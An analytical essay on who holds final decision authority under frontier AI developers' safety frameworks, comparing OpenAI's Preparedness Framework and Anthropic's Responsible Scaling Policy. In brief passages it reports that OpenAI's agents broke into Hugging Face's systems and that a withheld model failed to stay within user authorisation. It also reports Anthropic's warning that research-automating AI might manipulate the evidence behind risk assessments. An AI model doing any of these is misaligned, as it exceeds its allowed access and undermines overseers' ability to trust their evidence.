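# Who makes the final decision under frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

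## What is a safety framework, and which decisions does it assign?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI have all published one. In Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of an existential threat or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with lesser harms elsewhere, for instance in its usage rules.

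Anthropic published the first version of that policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original policy defined levels of capability, matched each to a set of protections, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. Frameworks of this kind later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

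In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and loosened that link. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones may set the pace. A framework with fewer automatic consequences leaves more decisions to the people who apply it, so it matters more who they are.

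### Thresholds, and why someone has to judge

A threshold is a level of dangerous capability that triggers extra safeguards or a decision once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model meets this threshold if it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

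No single test directly measures whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic has tried to quantify its threshold for automated research, but applying it still takes a lot of judgement. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automated AI research. "Dramatically" means at double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

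Because progress multiplies, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains a substantial part of the doubling.

To apply the threshold, someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, and then decide how much of the difference to attribute to automation. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

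Ordinary test results are ambiguous too, since a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw the ability out. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the model's abilities. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

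Well-informed outsiders can read the same evidence differently. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, drew on extensive non-public data from Anthropic for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

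Five days after that review came out, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, reported that this particular model had not met the threshold, but warned that the assessment was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Someone at Anthropic still had to decide which of these the threshold applies to, and how far a forecast may replace an observation.

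Once Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the automated-research threshold, it must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and whose public version omits important information. Risk Reports are Anthropic's periodic published assessments of its models' risks.

A company also sometimes has to make decisions before the evidence is conclusive. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presented preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet it. During the two weeks in between, the company had to choose how to handle the model while still unsure whether it met the threshold.

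### Safeguards, residual risk and safety cases

Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model. Anthropic's include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers, access controls, rewards for people who find ways around the protections, and security against theft of the model. The right mix depends on the model's stage of development and deployment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on isolated computing environments and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave. As access to the model widens, it relies more on the model's alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system.

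Residual risk is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic commits to analysing it for each kind of threat in its Risk Reports and to explaining whether the benefits justify it. Since safeguards rarely bring the risk to zero, someone needs the final decision authority, which is the power to decide whether the company will accept the remaining risk and go ahead.

The person who makes the final decision increasingly works from a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable in a given use. The practice comes from other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before it launches a model that has reached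 a relevant Critical Capability Level. It has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. It used to list specific controls for each level of capability, but for future levels it now asks what a strong argument for safety would have to show. This approach works better when tests go out of date, but Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Almost anyone can check off a fixed list of controls, whereas someone with authority has to judge whether an argument is good enough.

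### The decisions a framework can assign

It is tempting to think of all this as one decision, go or no-go. There are at least five:

- whether a model has reached a threshold;
- whether the safeguards are sufficient, given the residual risk;
- whether to release the model outside the company;
- whether to go on training the model, or to use it internally;
- whether to change the framework itself.

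The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. OpenAI found that Astra had reached its Critical threshold but prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. A company can also slow down without a safety incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report of 30 November 2026, Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, and it adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future models. A company could take any one of these steps without the others.

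OpenAI describes three stages (research in isolated environments, use by its own staff, then release) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If a framework names a decision-maker only for release, the company may have been using the model internally for some time before that person makes a decision.

Changing the framework can shape all four of the other decisions. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. It redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the May version and the one for automated research in the July version. Its stated aim was to capture the underlying dangers better, which is a good reason to revise a threshold, but whoever can redefine a threshold also has a say in whether the next model crosses it.

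### Recommending, approving and being told

A person or body can have one of several roles in each of these decisions. Some only make recommendations, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which examines the evidence and advises the company's leadership. Others must approve a model before it can go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, give this approval together.

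Some people learn of a decision only after others have made it. Reviewers examine the decision or the reasoning behind it and may criticise both, but they cannot stop it. Anthropic's outside reviewers, for example, can publish their disagreement with a Risk Report, but the company can proceed regardless. People who can reverse a decision after it is made have more power than reviewers, though that power is much less useful if they find out late.

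Companies often say their board of directors provides "oversight", which could mean almost any of these roles. A hypothetical example shows why this ambiguity matters.

Larch AI has trained a new model. On Monday its testers report that the model may have reached the company's threshold for biological weapons, though the results are mixed. The chief executive reads the safety case, finds it convincing and wants to release the model on Thursday. The board next meets in three weeks.

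Suppose first that, under Larch's framework, the board "has oversight" of such decisions. The chief executive can release the model on Thursday and send the directors a memo. They may challenge her decision at their meeting, and perhaps they can make her withdraw the model, but by then the public will have had it for more than two weeks. If Larch let people download the model, nobody can recall the copies.

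Now suppose that the board "must approve" the release. The developer then cannot release the model on Thursday unless the directors meet early and vote for it. If the same directors, with the same doubts and the same memo, do nothing, the model is not released, whereas under oversight it would be.

Real texts can be harder to interpret than Larch's. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its determinations at each stage may go to the Safety Advisory Group for review and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board for oversight. Readers can't tell from that sentence alone whether either body has to agree before a model advances. Anthropic is more explicit. Its board sometimes has to approve and is sometimes told afterwards, depending on how the company justifies going ahead.

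### Voluntary frameworks and compliance documents

Some companies now have both an older, voluntary policy and a newer compliance document, written to show how they meet legal requirements such as California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as voluntary when it announced the February 2026 rewrite.

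OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May. It covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, along with matters such as incident response and updates to the framework. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that it includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it cares about most and handles differing legal requirements in separate compliance frameworks. One reason it gives is that laws such as SB 53 may define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning.

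The two texts can therefore describe authority differently without either being wrong. A model might fall under the legal definition of a risk but not the voluntary one, or vice versa. A company might name a decision-maker in its voluntary framework but say only that senior management is responsible in the compliance document. Anyone describing who decides has to specify which text they are using.

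### Versions in force

The table gives the latest confirmed version of each text as of December 2026. OpenAI's is the least certain of the dated entries. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late September OpenAI was also working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases in training. A successor to version 2 may therefore already exist. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also have newer versions of their texts, and the current texts of the other four companies are unconfirmed.

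| Company | Text | Latest confirmed version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | 2 | April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance) | First published text | 28 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Separate compliance frameworks | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 |
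| Microsoft | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Amazon | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Meta | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

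## Who decides at OpenAI?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or one person the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. OpenAI calls this person "OpenAI Leadership". The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of leaders from across the company, makes recommendations that this person can accept or reject.

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold, at which a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

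### From test results to a release decision

OpenAI first has to establish whether the framework applies. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers existing models if a change, such as letting customers fine-tune them, makes the earlier reports out of date. If it is unclear whether a model is covered, the SAG decides.

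OpenAI then runs automated tests on the model. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results and anything that affects how to interpret them go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the SAG. OpenAI doesn't specify who writes the report.

After reading the report, the SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it hasn't and recommend no further action, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. The SAG also considers how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its finding.

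OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report for a model that has crossed a threshold. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses the residual risk. For instance, if a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI might argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and that monitoring catches users who get around the refusals.

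The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It has three options:

- recommend the release;
- ask for more evidence that the safeguards work;
- find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or a different kind of release.

The list doesn't include advising against release altogether, though the SAG could recommend conditions that OpenAI can't yet meet, which would temporarily have the same effect. OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

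The recommendation goes to Leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The decision depends heavily on how the word "sufficiently" is interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, calls version 2 clearer than its predecessor but objects that OpenAI doesn't state how much assurance its safeguards must provide. One reader of a Safeguards Report might demand near certainty while another accepts good odds, and both could claim to be following the framework. If the SAG and the chief executive disagree about this, the chief executive's standard prevails.

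### How much the SAG can settle

Leadership appoints the SAG's members and its Chair. Members serve one-year terms, and Leadership decides whether to reappoint them. If the group needs to settle its position, the Chair makes the final decision, so members who disagree can't outvote the Chair. OpenAI sets no minimum size for the group and doesn't specify whether Leadership can remove members before their term ends.

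Leadership can also decide without the SAG. OpenAI says the group does not have the ability to "filibuster", so it can't block a release by withholding its recommendation. This rule isn't limited to emergencies, and OpenAI already has a fast track for urgent risks, so the rule does more than serve the sensible purpose of stopping a deadlocked committee from delaying an urgent safety measure. As worded, it would let the chief executive approve a release before the SAG had finished its review.

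The SAG has more independence early in the process. It makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. This matters because if the SAG rules that a model is outside the framework, nobody has to write a Capabilities Report on it or decide whether it has reached a threshold. The SAG also approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm and the basis for its thresholds. It can ask for deep dives and independent expert opinions.

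It is less clear whether the SAG makes the final decision on thresholds. OpenAI writes that the group can "determine" that a model has crossed one, but it also gives Leadership "all final decisions". Suppose the SAG determines that a new model has reached the High biological threshold and that its safeguards are too weak, but the chief executive thinks the group is being overcautious and wants to release the model. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overrule the SAG's finding that the model reached the threshold.

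The chief executive could reject the finding and treat the model as below the threshold, or accept both the finding and the risk and release the model anyway. The second choice would seem to break OpenAI's rule that a model with High capability must have sufficient safeguards before release, unless Leadership's power to accept "any residual risks" extends to risks that the SAG considers too large.

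The wording favours the chief executive either way. OpenAI calls the SAG's determination of whether the framework covers a model "final", but not its determination of whether the model has crossed a threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary OpenAI released with version 2, describes the SAG's output as guidance that goes to Leadership for final decisions. The most natural reading is that the SAG makes a formal finding and Leadership decides what the company does about it.

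A formal finding by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) still puts some pressure on the chief executive, because staff might find out if it were overruled. OpenAI commits to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of its recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. The public might not find out, because OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for a major release, but not the SAG's recommendation.

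### If a competitor goes first

Section 4.3 of the framework deals with marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, with information to support that claim.

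The clause refers only to "we", so it is unclear who makes these judgements. Judging from other passages, the SAG would probably do the analysis, because it already considers the risk from other companies' models when it assesses safeguards. The chief executive would presumably decide whether to lower the bar, since Leadership makes all final decisions.

That decision would probably come when a competitor already had a powerful model on the market and OpenAI's own model was waiting for release. Someone would have to judge whether weaker safeguards would make the world more dangerous. Outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change, although the clause doesn't require it to do so before the release.

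### What was different in 2023

The chief executive had final authority from the start. The December 2023 beta version of the framework made Leadership the "default decision-maker on all decisions" and already included the sentence about filibustering (OpenAI, 2023).

The earlier version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave people other than Leadership more of a formal role. Leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in consultation with the board. The SAG's Chair sent each case to the board as well as to Leadership, and a dedicated Preparedness team reported every month to the SAG, Leadership and the board. None of these arrangements appears in version 2.

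The beta version also had a fixed limit. OpenAI scored each model's risk from low to critical, and it could release only models that scored "medium" or below with their safeguards in place. The limit was not completely rigid, because Leadership also had the final decision on changes to the scores. But a chief executive who wanted to release a model that scored above "medium" first had to lower its score, either by adding protections or by revising the assessment. Version 2 replaced the limit with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient, so the chief executive now only has to be satisfied with them.

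### The compliance document

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's May 2026 compliance document, adds no new decision-maker for releases. A model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and OpenAI may deploy it, but the document doesn't identify who approves it. OpenAI has to write down why the risk is acceptable, taking into account recommendations from the SAG and outside experts where appropriate. For more detail, the document refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which gives Leadership the final decision.

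OpenAI names OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for complying with the EU's Code of Practice. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator can therefore tell which company to hold responsible, but not who at that company approved a given model.

The reference to Appendix B doesn't settle who decides in every case, because Appendix B sets out the SAG's duties only for releases within the Preparedness Framework's scope. The compliance document covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election, whereas OpenAI took persuasion out of the framework in April 2025. It also covers much smaller harms than the framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The chief executive probably decides in these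 cases too, but readers have to infer that.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SAG relies on other people at OpenAI to run the tests and write the reports. The beta version of the framework gave most of this work to the Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which relied on that report, the work went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

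OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both accounts have different people leading the work on different risks, but they differ on whether those people still make up a team.

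Under version 2, the SAG makes the finding on whether a model has reached a critical threshold, and Leadership makes the final decision. The Preparedness team has no formal role in either, although The Next Web wrote that a named team "owned" the call on the threshold under the old structure. Disbanding the team would therefore not have changed who decides, but it could have changed the evidence that the SAG and Leadership see.

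If the Financial Times is right, the SAG may now receive separate assessments from specialists who work alongside the people building the models. These specialists would know the models well, which The Next Web says is why many security organisations have moved in this direction. But they might also feel more pressure to release a product. And perhaps nobody would be responsible for noticing when two moderately worrying results, say in hacking and in working without supervision, are more serious in combination.

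If OpenAI is right, Jain can combine the separate assessments, and the SAG would then depend heavily on what one executive's organisation passes on. In both cases, the SAG can ask for a deep dive when a report seems to lack detail, provided it can tell that something is missing.

Whether researchers are willing to speak up also affects this evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they published an open letter to the board, the SAG and others, and warned that staff might become less willing to discuss risks openly. OpenAI replied that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. If the researchers' warning is correct, the SAG could miss risks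 that staff already know about.

Outside assessors may fill some of the gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they get access to models still in training, source code, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. The first assessments also focus on training and internal use rather than release.

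### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory, which studies what an object makes it possible for people to do, to reach the conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They classified how strongly the provisions of version 2 push Leadership, the SAG and the board's safety committee towards or away from an action. A provision may allow, encourage, discourage, request, demand or refuse an action. In this scheme, people can get around everything except a demand or a refusal.

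They also compared the risks OpenAI had chosen to evaluate with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts risks from the research literature into 24 categories. OpenAI had prioritized risks in only three of them, and even for those the framework requested but did not require evaluations.

Coggins and colleagues use the same classification to conclude that the chief executive can release models with very dangerous capabilities, especially if other developers do so. Version 2 allows Leadership to reject the SAG's advice or bypass the group. The only outright refusal they identify applies to the SAG, which cannot block a decision by Leadership. They add that the board's committee is a weak check because the chief executive helps to lead it.

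That last claim is the easiest to challenge because it relies on OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's founding, which listed Altman as one of its leaders. The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* that OpenAI later announced it would make the committee independent, with the power to delay releases. It is hard to see how the committee could be independent with the chief executive among its leaders.

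The best reply to the rest of the argument is that hardly any voluntary policy could pass the test. Coggins and colleagues stress that the framework is materially just a PDF file, but so are most corporate policies. They acknowledge that they examined only OpenAI's framework, so their results can't show that it is weaker than its competitors' frameworks. A framework can also be useful without a guarantee, because a company may follow a rule that nobody can force it to follow. If the rule is public, staff, journalists and regulators can notice when the company breaks it.

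OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because of the model's cyber capabilities, and in September it decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI does not simply release whatever it builds, but they do not guarantee future caution, since the people who made them could have chosen otherwise. Coggins and colleagues are right that the chief executive may overrule the SAG, as OpenAI itself states. How much this matters depends on how well the board's oversight works and on who the chief executive is.

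### Who made the actual decisions?

OpenAI's announcements about Astra reveal little about whether Leadership has ever gone against the SAG's advice. They use "we" for both OpenAI's conclusions and the release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 7 August, says that test results and expert assessments "led us to conclude last night" that Critical capabilities were possible. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that "we now believe" Astra meets the threshold. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) opens with "we are releasing".

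"We" might mean the SAG in the first two cases and the chief executive in the third, or it might just be how companies write. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who decided in August to slow Astra down.

Version 2 requires OpenAI to give its reasons for a release, but a system card can do that without revealing whether Leadership followed the SAG's recommendation or whether the chief executive made the decision personally.

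The withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shows why the second point matters. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the decision to the company and quoted Jain, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised. Jain may have made the decision as the chief executive's designee, advised on it, or only explained it to the press.

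OpenAI places no limits on whom the chief executive may designate and doesn't commit to announcing the choice. If the chief executive designated the head of safety, the same person would supervise the evidence and accept the risk. A designee who ran a product team would have a commercial interest in the release.

OpenAI's rewrite of the framework could clear this up. OpenAI decided on the rewrite partly because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Constantin reported that outside organisations are to take part. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. But Astra reached one before the update, and by late November there was no sign that OpenAI had published a replacement.

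OpenAI wrote in November that the SAG "may" review its determinations, whereas version 2 has the group review every release that the framework covers. The SAG could therefore see fewer cases under the new rules, or the wording could just be loose.

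## Who decides at Anthropic?

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) share the decision that OpenAI leaves to its chief executive. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, they both approve each Risk Report and any resulting plans to release or develop models. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust, whose trustees are meant to be financially independent of Anthropic, elects part of the board.

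These rules are fairly clear for the Risk Reports but much less clear for a model that Anthropic releases between reports, which can easily happen because the reports come out every three to six months.

### How a Risk Report gets approved

Under section 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's specialists first assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The drafters may use these comments to improve the report, but they don't have to. The internal comments go to the chief executive and the RSO along with the report, so the people who decide should still see any internal objections the drafters ignored.

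One of the reviewers may be an AI model. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of misalignment, the risk that models act on goals their developers didn't intend. A model may well spot errors that people miss. But in its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point. The chief executive and the RSO would then have to consider whether a model had distorted the report they were given.

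The two officers "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on what to do about any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They could find an assessment adequate and still reject a planned release because of the risks it describes. If they found an assessment inadequate, they would presumably delay the plans until someone had improved it, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly require this.

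After approving a report, the officers promptly send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. When Anthropic commissions a formal outside review, it sends the reviewers the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have normally made their decision by then, so a formal review is more likely to influence the next decision than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust review a report, and that it may later require this.

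At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the final report without redactions. Before July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the unredacted report, but this larger group now gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. This is still more than OpenAI promises its staff, who can request a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Anthropic's employees can compare the public version with the one they read and complain if it is misleading, although most of them will see the report only after the officers have approved it.

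### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO in section 4 of the policy:

- proposing changes to the policy when they are needed;
- approving "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on Anthropic's risk assessments;
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy;
- overseeing how Anthropic implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
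- receiving and dealing with reports of possible violations;
- making judgement calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

The last duty matters because the outcome of a dispute over wording can determine what the company has to do. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy in the first version of its policy with tests it thought were better. The policy was ambiguous, and on one reading Anthropic should have formally updated it before replacing the tests. Under version 3.4, the RSO would decide which reading was right.

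An interpretation also needs fewer approvals than an amendment, which has to go to the board. It isn't always obvious whether a question calls for an interpretation or an amendment. Suppose that AI speeds up Anthropic's research enormously, but other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. In July 2026 Anthropic amended its policy to say that this would not meet its threshold for automated research. The amendment required the board's approval, but the RSO could arguably have given the same answer as a judgement call, without asking anyone.

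Staff can report suspected violations to the RSO or to others, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a board member. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, though Anthropic has a separate, more detailed policy on reporting violations.

### Who holds the post, and who chooses the holder

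The last confirmed holder of the post is Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. He took over in October 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and then chief technology officer, according to the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. Kaplan probably still held the post in early 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, lists the "CSO", presumably the chief science officer, among those who could block a major advance under version 3.0.

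Anthropic describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff". It doesn't say who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. The chief executive probably has a large say in all three, as chief executives usually do with senior staff, but the board could also be involved. OpenAI is more explicit about its Safety Advisory Group, whose members Leadership appoints for one year at a time.

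Anthropic also sets no conflict-of-interest rules for the RSO, though it bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. A co-founder who also leads the company's science could hardly meet that standard, because he would normally own shares. He would also have a professional stake in seeing the research go ahead.

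There is still a good case for choosing such a person. A chief science officer understands the models and can tell when a report understates a problem. A co-founder is also harder to sideline than a compliance manager several levels down. But this protection comes from the person's standing in the company, and the policy doesn't require the next RSO to have that standing. A future chief executive might prefer someone easier to persuade.

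### What if the two officers disagree?

Anthropic has no tie-breaking rule for when the chief executive finds a Risk Report convincing but the RSO refuses to approve it. For example, Anthropic's specialists might write a report that supports releasing a powerful new model, and the RSO might think it underestimates how easily users could get around the safeguards.

The most natural reading is that the release can't go ahead unless both approve, because Anthropic requires the approval of "the CEO and RSO". Elsewhere, the policy uses "or" when one party's judgement is enough. For example, a report counts as significantly redacted if, in the judgement of "the RSO, CEO, Board, or LTBT" (the Trust), the public version leaves out too much for readers to assess its conclusions. The RSO also has a duty to approve deployment decisions, which would mean little if the CEO could approve them alone.

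thezvi reads version 3.0 in a similar way and counts its "veto points" among the few commitments that seem to matter. But he also thinks that the policy as a whole comes down to trust, because Anthropic can change it at any time and designed it to be flexible. The word "veto" is his and doesn't appear in the policy.

If each officer has a veto, the RSO's is less secure than the chief executive's, because the chief executive may be able to replace the RSO. The RSO also has no explicit right to take a disagreement to the board. The officers have to inform the board and the Trust after they approve a report, but they don't have to say that one of them refused to approve an earlier draft, or that the RSO gave in after weeks of argument. The directors would see the staff's objections in the internal feedback, but they might not see the RSO's.

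A veto also does less to control models that are already in use. If the RSO refuses to approve the release of a new model, the model stays inside the company. But if the RSO refuses to approve a Risk Report because it understates the danger of a model that customers already use, the model remains available unless someone decides to withdraw it. The policy doesn't specify who would make that decision. The RSO's refusal would mainly put Anthropic at risk of missing the deadline for its report.

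Even with these weaknesses, the RSO has a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the group. On the most natural reading of Anthropic's policy, its chief executive would have to persuade an RSO who objected, get someone else appointed or break the rule. Any of these would take some time and effort, and staff would probably notice the last two.

Under the policy, the officers mostly have to weigh the risks against the benefits themselves. The exceptions are a few commitments that depend on competitors, such as one to delay development if Anthropic is clearly in the lead and can't yet make a strong case for safety. If both officers think the benefits outweigh the risks, the requirement for two approvals doesn't stop them from going ahead.

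### Releases between Risk Reports

Anthropic states that it won't publish a Risk Report with each new model. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. A model can therefore be public for some time before a Risk Report has to include it. Suppose a report published on 30 March has a coverage date of 1 March. It doesn't have to cover a model released on 10 March, and the next report may not appear until the end of September, more than six months after the model's release.

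Who has to approve the release on 10 March? Two clauses could apply, and they give different answers.

Under section 3.4, the chief executive and the RSO decide on the deployment plans that follow from a Risk Report. If the previous report had set out plans for this model, they might have approved its release months earlier, perhaps before Anthropic had finished training it. That approval would satisfy section 3.4, but they would have relied on a forecast of the model's abilities. If the earlier plans didn't include the model, section 3.4 doesn't clearly apply.

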